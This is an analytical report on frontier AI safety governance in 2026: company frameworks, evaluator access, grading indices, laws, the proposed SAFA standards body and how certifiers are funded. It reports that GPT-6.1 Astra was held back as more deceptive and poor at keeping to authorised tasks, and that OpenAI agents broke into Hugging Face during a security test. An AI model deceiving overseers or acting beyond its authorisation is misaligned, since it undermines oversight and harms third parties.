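On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after its own tests of an upcoming model, Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" abilities in cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

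In between, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework and had added monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%. OpenAI added safeguards and still classified Astra as Critical under the existing rules, so the revision seems less suspicious than if the company had loosened its rules just as a model reached the top threshold.

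The clearest case of a company's own rule restraining it came later that month, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

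OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 suggests that it takes its standards seriously. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from its published framework, which has no pass mark for honesty, and they cannot easily check that GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, praised the framework's structure but found that it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it didn't specify how much confidence in the safeguards was required.

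OpenAI has since proposed stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also dated 28 September, argues that companies should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at three stages: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. By December the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

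### Three dismissals and an evaluator's access

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

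Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers shared something they should have kept secret. The case still shows how much an evaluator depends on the company's employees. METR can run tests on a model, but it needs staff to tell it which training runs went badly and which tests are misleading. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, METR could learn less from employees even if it keeps its formal access.

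Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to.

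*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

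These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also give it some control over the kind of evidence at issue in the October dispute. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He also suspects that Goodfire is doing something closer to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If so, ISO would still count Goodfire's work as first-party.

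### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and five of the companies answered the survey. Seven experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
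|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers mainly criticised the frameworks for having "weak teeth". They wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. Anthropic led on frameworks despite its February retreat, so its high rank reflects the weakness of competitors' frameworks as much as the quality of its own.

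The index reflects the institute's views as well as the companies' conduct. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Panel members also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. The ranking of the top companies is plausible, but small differences in score mean little. The grades also predate the shelving of GPT-6.1, the dismissals and Anthropic's pause.

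*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how much companies disclose about their models. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risk tests and effects on society. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six themselves, then invited companies to respond.

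The indicators are demanding. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no point for explaining how it acquired its training data, although the company had named public information, partners, users and human trainers as broad sources.

The average score on the index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed many indicators and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from these changes. The five FMF members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, FMF membership is associated with a minimum of openness but not much more. A company could also score well by disclosing weak safeguards in detail, so the index cannot replace a test of safety.

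### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The companies therefore influenced the form of those laws before any legislature voted on them.

| Law | In force | Does it fix the framework's content? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
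| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | It lists topics to cover, but the company sets thresholds and safeguards | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, full enforcement since August 2026 | Partly: it requires companies to test for and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code names four that a framework must cover | The European Commission can evaluate models |

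SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million. But it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's original promise to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company would have had to explain why it changed the promise but would not have needed permission.

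New York's law also requires companies to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* of November 2026. The law gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU goes furthest towards fixing what these frameworks contain. Its code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that follows the code must address manipulation even if, like OpenAI, it has dropped the subject from its own framework. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify its choice to the Commission, which can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

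Companies can also keep their legal duties apart from their voluntary promises. Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator can enforce the compliance documents, but the more ambitious promises may remain voluntary.

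Illinois will be the first state to require an outside audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This could turn some first-party checks into third-party ones, provided the auditors control their own work. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework could honestly pass a company with low standards, just as a carbon auditor could when using a generous counting method.

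## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set common rules for frontier developers and their auditors through the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They had not launched it by early December 2026 but hoped to do so by early 2027. The companies have published no charter, and most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

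### How the government dropped out

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body on 14 July 2026 in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

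In Hassabis's plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to eventually write secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

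The proposal quickly won support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to systems that were too dangerous.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body (the story also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the SEC would supervise the new body. The SEC was a natural choice because, as Kahn explains, no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations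 and oversee them.

The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Li Jia, summarising The Information's report, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times.

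On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. The body's name, the timetable and the decision to go ahead without government oversight rest only on unnamed sources.

### What SAFA would do

The same sources describe four functions:

- Testing: SAFA would set standards for safety tests before a model's release and support third parties that carry them out.

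- Incidents: it would set rules for how developers report safety and security failures.

- Existing promises: it would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into specific practices.

- Auditors: it would decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

The third function could fix a weakness in the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, had no pass mark for alignment tests when the company held back GPT-6.1. A common standard could set one, and outsiders could then check whether a company had applied it.

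Rules for auditors may be the most urgent, because the White House's end-of-year deadline for developers to hire auditors will probably pass before SAFA has decided who is qualified.

Under this plan, SAFA would write the rules and approve the auditors, two of the four jobs in forest and carbon certification. As of September, the companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Li reports that some members of the group planning SAFA thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up with frontier models. CAISI's director had resigned in July after about three months.

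Other basic questions are still open:

- Membership: the companies have not decided who can join. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reports that the standards would be voluntary. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

- Board: nobody has reported who would appoint it or whether outsiders would have a vote.

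- Funding: Hassabis expected most of the money for his version to come from industry, but there are no reported terms for SAFA.

- Enforcement: the companies have not explained what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

The planning group has discussed candidates for the top posts. The three companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser and venture capitalist, to be chief executive, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. Others the group has discussed include former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not contacted everyone on the list.

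Barnes would bring some independence, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. But METR evaluates AI companies and might need SAFA's approval to work as an auditor, so she would have a conflict of interest if she kept both jobs.

### How FINRA works

FINRA's punishments have force because US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally cannot keep selling shares to the public.

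The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve changes to its rules. It can also discipline FINRA, as it did FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), in 1996. The SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that trading firms had unduly influenced how it regulated them. NASD had to make 14 changes, including adding more independent and public representatives to its governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

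FINRA's board now has 16 to 25 members, and public governors outnumber industry governors. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC for permission to reverse that majority. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. A 13-member board, for example, would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive.

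FINRA argues that NASD's 2006 sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the 1996 changes, and that professional staff control enforcement decisions. The first point is true, but brokerage firms benefit from lenient rules whether or not their regulator owns a stock market. They also already have considerable influence at FINRA, which in July re-elected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James, as chair of its board (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

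Gold Standard's NGO supporters lost their formal power without any public authority having to approve the change, whereas FINRA would need such approval. SAFA's outside directors could lose their power the same way if no government agency supervised SAFA.

Even with its legal powers, FINRA has critics. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG is not a neutral observer, because it advises lawyers in securities cases, but if the power was needed, it is hard to explain why FINRA did not use it that year.

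The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with SAFA. The last column relies on unnamed sources.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary at first, then compulsory for frontier models sold in the US | Voluntary standards, membership undecided |
| Board | Public majority, which FINRA wants to end | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
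| Funding | Brokerage firms | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |

Like FINRA, SAFA would come from the industry, but it would lack two of FINRA's main strengths, compulsory membership and a public supervisor. It could choose to adopt a public majority or a system of fines, but a company that disliked a fine could leave. Unless a government later makes participation compulsory, SAFA will have more in common with PEFC or the FMF than with FINRA.

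### The case for letting the industry start

Supporters can point to speed, because the three companies can agree on rules without waiting for legislation and change them quickly. None of the main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December. Axios reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had already forced the administration to improvise restrictions on new models twice that summer. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every three months, a pace that few legislatures or regulators could match.

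The companies also have the relevant expertise. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems cannot adequately detect the risks of advanced models or judge the companies' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). As his title suggests, giving a private body public powers raises constitutional questions. A voluntary SAFA should mostly avoid these questions, but they would arise if Congress made its tests compulsory.

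These are good reasons for the companies to help write technical standards, since they know most about how their models fail, but weaker reasons for leaving out the government. An industry body can hire the same engineers and buy the same computers under federal supervision, as Hassabis assumed in his own proposal. The better argument for leaving out the government is that no supervised body is available. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that this administration will accept.

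### Rules for rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they would protect.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry. If SAFA required companies to monitor users for attempted cyberattacks and to withdraw a model when a serious flaw appeared, OpenAI could do both on its own servers, but a developer that had released its model's files could do neither, because copies would already be on other people's computers. The rule might be justified, since open models do carry this risk, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. A body would have to hear from both sides to weigh these effects fairly.

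Hassabis's proposal partly dealt with the problem. It gave open-source representatives seats on the board and exempted models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. SAFA has not publicly promised such seats. It would also set the frontier threshold, so its founders could influence which competitors had to follow their rules.

Voluntary standards cannot by themselves keep a rival off the market. They could do so in practice if large customers, insurers or governments refused to do business with developers that did not meet them. SAFA would then have the kind of commercial leverage that the FSC gets from retailers, which would make its rules more effective and more useful against competitors.

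Other critics expect SAFA to be too soft. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, as Hassabis proposed, but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making it compulsory. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance. He sees a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight. One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern without necessarily solving the problem.

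SAFA could be both too lenient and unfair to rivals. Google could easily afford an expensive audit with a low pass mark, but the cost could be a serious burden for a smaller company, even one with safer models.

The lack of a public supervisor could also limit what SAFA does about the most serious risks. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. If three competitors arranged a slowdown privately, they could face the antitrust problem that already makes the FMF's members cautious.

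### Conditions for a trustworthy body

The most detailed advice on design came from three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that takes no position of its own. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, responded in July to the plans for a body under the SEC, two months before news of SAFA. They thought the FINRA model could work under these conditions:

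- Separate the work. One body should define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies. The companies can pay for shared testing tools, but institutions that serve the public interest should run the tests.

- Tie funding to access. Companies should commit to both for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either.

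- Plan for secrets. A test may reveal how to carry out an attack, so the body needs rules from the start on what to publish, what to tell only the developer and what to classify.

- Make evaluation a profession. Evaluators need stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that they do not treat the job as a step towards working for an AI company.

- Admit uncertainty. A certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date, so the body should certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring, and call its early findings provisional.

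- Give outsiders seats. Allied governments and public-interest groups should have places in the body, with protected funding for tests of effects on rights such as privacy.

SAFA's plan conflicts most clearly with the first condition, because three AI companies are designing the body that would define a safe model. The condition is demanding but not unrealistic, because writing standards costs far less than running large tests and foundations have already contributed to the FMF's research fund.

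The condition on access matters because a model can do harm before its release. Li reports that in one of OpenAI's security tests, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. SAFA's incident rules might require OpenAI to report such a case, but tests just before release would come too late to prevent it. Outside evaluators would need access to models during development.

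Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the industry can provide a neutral organiser itself. They propose that a small coalition, including a civil-society group and measurement specialists, work with the companies and the government to draft a fuller design. The three companies could still invite such a group to help write SAFA's charter before SAFA launches.

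## Who pays each body, and what the payment rewards

SAFA's founders have not said who will pay for it, and the funding source could affect how strict it is. A body paid for each approval has a reason to approve more, while one that depends on a few companies' dues has a reason to keep those companies happy. Each developer pays for its own safety framework.

| Body | Latest annual income | Main source | Income rises with |
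|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | $81.0 million (2024) | Annual fees from certified companies (86%) | The number and size of certified companies |
| PEFC | 6.4 million Swiss francs (2025) | Members' fees (about 75%) | The number of members and what each pays |
| Gold Standard | Perhaps $8–20 million from issuing credits (2025, an estimate) | Fees per credit | Credits issued |
| Verra | More than $30 million (2025, unaudited) | Fees from carbon projects, plus grants | Tonnes claimed |
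| FMF | $3 million (fiscal 2025) | Members' fees | The number of members and what each pays |

### The FSC's fee on certified companies

The FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) report income of $81.0 million for 2024, of which 86% came from an annual administration fee. The FSC bills certification bodies according to which companies each has certified, and they pass the cost on. Another 10% came from its subsidiary ASI, which audits the certification bodies. Members' fees brought in only $290,000, or 0.4%, and donations $49,000.

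Certified companies provide most of the FSC's money, but their fees do not give them a vote. The FSC's more than 1,200 members elect the board and contribute about $240 each on average. A timber company can also join as a member, but paying a larger certificate fee would not give it more votes in the economic chamber.

Under FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* policy, companies that process or trade wood pay a fee based on their turnover. The policy divides them into seven classes, and each company pays a base fee for its class plus a further amount on any turnover above the class minimum. SAI Global (2022), a certification body, gave the example of a factory with sales of $7,500,450, which would have paid $1,353.27 under that year's rates, or about 18 cents for every $1,000 of sales.

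The turnover includes uncertified wood, according to a *Self-Declaration Form* for certified companies. A paper merchant with one certified product therefore pays as much as a merchant of the same size that sells only certified paper. The FSC earns more when a company joins or grows, but not when it switches more of its sales to certified wood.

Losing one ordinary company would hardly affect the FSC's budget, since the fee brought in a little over $1,000 per certificate in 2024. But a strict new rule could affect thousands of companies at once. If companies that together paid a tenth of the fees had left, the FSC would have lost $7.0 million, slightly more than that year's operating surplus of $6.6 million. The FSC adjusts its bills every quarter for certificates that end, so its income would have fallen within months.

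The FSC does have savings to cushion such a loss. At the end of 2024 it held $60 million in cash, enough for nearly ten months of spending. It can also raise its fees. FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025) announced a 5.7% inflation adjustment from January 2026. Based on 2024's fee income, this would bring in about $4 million more a year, even with no new certificates.

### PEFC's members pay and vote

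PEFC's international organisation had an income of about 6.4 million Swiss francs in 2025, up from 5.9 million in 2024, according to PEFC (2026). Membership fees apparently made up three quarters of its income in both years. The FSC's income in 2024 was about 12 times as large, though national organisations with their own budgets do much of PEFC's work.

Votes in PEFC increase with fees, so the national members who provide most of the money also control the rules. PEFC does not charge them for each favourable decision, but it could lose a country's fees if it suspends that country's scheme. A member with seven votes presumably pays far more than a member with one, which makes a large scheme harder to suspend than a small one.

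### A tenth of the credits, a tenth of the income

Carbon registries charge mainly by the credit or the tonne. Verra (2026) charges $0.23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a project claims to have avoided or removed. Gold Standard's *Fee Schedule* (2025) sets a standard fee of $0.25 for each credit, or $0.20 in the least developed countries.

Suppose a cookstove project could claim 1,000,000 credits under a generous baseline but only 100,000 under a strict one. The fixed fees in the table are for listing, registering and checking the project once:

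| | 1,000,000 credits | 100,000 credits | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verra's levy | $230,000 | $23,000 | $207,000 |
| Verra's fixed fees | $7,750 | $7,750 | None |
| Gold Standard's credit fee | $250,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Gold Standard's fixed fees | $5,500 | $5,500 | None |

A tenfold difference is realistic, since the main study of cookstoves found that projects received about nine credits for every tonne of emissions they actually cut. To recover its $207,000, Verra would have to attract and review nine more projects of the smaller size.

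Verra has removed part of the temptation to approve too many credits. An earlier version of its *Program Fee Schedule* set a levy of $0.20 for each credit issued, but the current levy is based on the amount claimed. If a project claims 1,000,000 tonnes and Verra's reviewers allow only 100,000, Verra still collects $230,000, or $2.30 per credit issued. The reviewers can therefore cut a claim without reducing Verra's income. An outright rejection presumably brings in no levy, however, because developers pay it when they request the credits.

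A stricter method also reduces Verra's income, because developers then claim fewer tonnes. The temptation to be lenient is therefore strongest when Verra writes or approves methods, and the largest errors in its forest credits also arose at that stage.

Verra also earns money from credits that should not have been issued. At $0.20 each, the levy on C-Quest's five million excess credits would have come to about $1 million. Verra currently waives the cancellation fee when a developer cancels credits to make up for excess ones, but its fee schedule has no rule on what happens to the levy it has already collected. If Verra had to spend that money on replacement credits, it would have a financial reason to catch errors early.

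Verra used to pay royalties to whoever wrote its carbon methods, but its current schedule lists such payments only for plastic credits and a programme on sustainable development. Verra also now leads most work on carbon methods itself. A company apparently no longer earns royalties for writing a new carbon method, though it can still profit from using a generous one.

Developers can pay Gold Standard either $0.25 per credit or $0.15 per credit plus 2% of their credits. Gold Standard earns more from the second option if it can sell its share for more than $5 per credit, so it has a direct interest in credits that buyers value.

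That interest is too small to offset the loss of volume. In the example, Gold Standard earns the equivalent of $250,000 under the generous baseline if credits sell for $5 each. Credits would have to sell for $117.50 each for it to earn as much under the strict baseline.

Both registries also collect most of their money before anyone uses the credits, and charge only $0.02 when a buyer retires one. Gold Standard reports that its projects issued 81 million credits in 2025, while buyers retired 37 million. At the full rate, fees on the issued credits would come to about $20 million. At the lowest cash rate, $0.10 for projects in the least developed countries that also hand over a share of their credits, they would come to about $8 million plus 1.6 million credits.

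Another registry, ACR, charges nothing to issue credits but charges a fee for each one when the holder activates it (ACR, 2026). ACR is paid later, but it still earns more when there are more credits.

Even the price of faster service can depend on volume. ESG Post's *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews* describes a pilot that let developers pay to move up the queue through September 2026. The fee depended on how many credits they expected, starting at $10,000 for projects with fewer than 100,000. Verra promised to spend the money on more reviewers, which would also help other developers.

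### Does trust pay?

A registry with a bad reputation may lose buyers, and developers may then take their projects elsewhere. Buyers seem to pay more for credits they trust. Stone's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* reports figures from Sylvera, a company that rates carbon credits. Retirements across the market fell 4.5% in 2025, to 168 million credits, but higher prices for higher-integrity projects raised the market's value 6%, to more than $1 billion.

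The higher prices mostly benefit the developers and traders who sell the credits. Verra charges the same levy whether a credit sells for $2 or $20, so it gains only if the higher price attracts more projects. Both registries also charge $0.05 per credit for a label showing that it meets the Paris Agreement's trading rules. Labelling all 100,000 credits in the example would bring in $5,000, compared with the loss of more than $200,000.

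Registries sometimes act against their short-term interest. Gold Standard would lose up to $2 million a year if its stricter, Paris-aligned baselines cut issuance by a tenth from its 2025 level. It may have judged that access to official markets, such as the airlines' offsetting scheme, was worth more.

Verra's finances after the 2023 scandal are harder to interpret. In a stakeholder update, Verra (2026) reported a loss of about $1 million for 2025, compared with $19 million for 2024, after cutting expenses by about a third and increasing revenue by almost 10%. A separate announcement by Verra (2026) put 2025 revenue at more than $30 million. These figures imply that in 2024 Verra spent roughly $46 million and took in about $27 million.

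The 2024 loss could mean that the scandal drove business away, but it could also reflect a weak market or too much spending. The growth in 2025 is not clear evidence of recovering trust either. Verra says fewer credits were issued across the market that year, so volume probably does not explain the growth. Verra had raised its levy for most projects from January, and grants had become a "meaningful part" of its finances, but the early figures do not show how much each contributed. Its chief executive spoke of "very tough decisions", but Verra gave no staff numbers.

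A shortage of money can also weaken the checks. In 2025, Verra cut its spending and shortened its reviews by 30% to 70%, depending on the type. Digital tools may explain the faster reviews, but outsiders need to know whether the reviewers still find as many errors. Verra has promised to publish scorecards on its auditors' performance, which would provide some of this information.

According to its accounts, the FSC made small losses in 2016 and 2017. Greenpeace International, a famous founder, left in 2018. The FSC then made a surplus in every year up to 2024, and its net assets grew from $15 million at the end of 2018 to $56 million. Greenpeace's departure evidently did not drive away enough companies to hurt the FSC's finances, perhaps because their customers still wanted the label. An NGO's departure may matter financially only if it changes what large buyers ask for.

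### The FMF's few payers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) certifies nothing, so its funding does not reward it for granting more approvals. It says its members' fees fund it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If its six members split the 2025 revenue equally, each paid $500,000.

For the largest members, $3 million is a trivial amount. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or roughly $3 million every five minutes. The members could increase the FMF's budget tenfold with little effect on their own finances, so they have chosen to keep it small.

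The FMF's small budget limits what it can do independently. According to its annual report, programmes accounted for 55% to 61% of spending in those two years. Its work on biological risks, cyberattacks, security and safety frameworks therefore probably cost less than $2 million a year, excluding research grants, which have a separate fund. The FSC's staff costs are more than seven times the FMF's total revenue.

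Having so few payers is a greater risk to the FMF's independence. If one of six equal contributors left, the FMF would lose a sixth of its income. The FSC would have to lose more than 12,000 average certificates to lose a similar share. The members' three-year commitment makes a sudden departure less likely, but a member that disliked the FMF's guidance could still refuse to pay for more of it. Members may never need to threaten this, because their own employees sit on the board.

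### Other ways to pay

A flat fee would remove the reward for larger claims. Verra's levy of $0.23 per credit would raise $253,000 from two projects claiming 1,000,000 and 100,000 tonnes. A flat fee of $126,500 each would raise the same amount, and Verra would no longer gain from a generous baseline. But the smaller project would pay about $1.27 per credit, and Verra would still earn more by accepting more projects.

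A charge based on a project's physical size would be fairer to small projects. Verra already has one for developers who use its new method for avoided deforestation. They pay $10,000 plus $0.25 per hectare, up to $150,000, for data on the risk of deforestation. The charge doesn't depend on how many credits the forest earns, so Verra could replace part of its levy with something similar. Verra would still have an incentive to certify larger areas.

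A levy set by law deals with the risk that payers will leave. The Financial Conduct Authority charges the financial firms it regulates in Britain an annual fee. Most pay a minimum, and larger ones pay a variable amount on top (FCA, 2026). A bank that dislikes one of the regulator's decisions still has to pay. Canada likewise requires companies that make or import tobacco to cover the cost of some of the government's work on tobacco, and their first payments were due by 30 November 2026 (Government of Canada).

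A similar levy could give an AI standards body far more money than the FMF has. A charge of 0.01% on Alphabet's 2024 revenue alone would have raised $35 million. But imposing a levy would require a law, and the companies could lobby to keep the rate low.

An endowment would let a body live on the investment returns from a large donation instead of relying on customers or annual dues. If a body could safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, the FMF would need $75 million to replace its members' fees, and the FSC about $2 billion to replace its whole income. An endowment is therefore more realistic for a small body that writes standards than for a worldwide certification scheme. Donors could still influence the body by choosing its first trustees.

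Grants and public money also do not reward volume. Verra expects grants to provide more of its income, but grants run out, and donors may have their own preferences about which projects succeed. Government funding can last longer and does not depend on the industry's goodwill, but a government can cut it or provide too little, as some of SAFA's planners thought had happened at CAISI.

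## How the seven cases measure up to ISEAL's codes of good practice

ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, writes rules for standard-setters. It dates from 2002, according to the Union of International Associations, and the FSC was an early member. ISEAL's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) counts 49 members at the end of that year, in industries from seafood to jewellery. Members can share research and training without proving that they follow ISEAL's rules. Only 19 of the 49 were "Code Compliant", a status that requires an evaluation.

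### From three codes to one

ISEAL used to have three separate codes. *Setting Social and Environmental Standards* (2014) covered writing the rules, and an assurance code covered checking that companies follow them. *Assessing the Impacts of Social and Environmental Standards Systems* required schemes to evaluate their effects and publish the results.

ISEAL merged the three codes into its *Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems* (2023) and added requirements on areas such as data and companies' claims about their certificates. The new Code took effect in March 2024, and Version 1.1 replaced it in September 2025. ISEAL says the update did not change how much a scheme must do to comply.

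The Code is meant for schemes that set sustainability standards, measure or verify performance, and allow claims about the results. Seven of its requirements are especially useful for comparing the bodies:

- Balanced decisions: the group that decides on a standard must be open to all stakeholders and include people the scheme affects. It should seek consensus, and its voting rules must prevent any one group from controlling the outcome.

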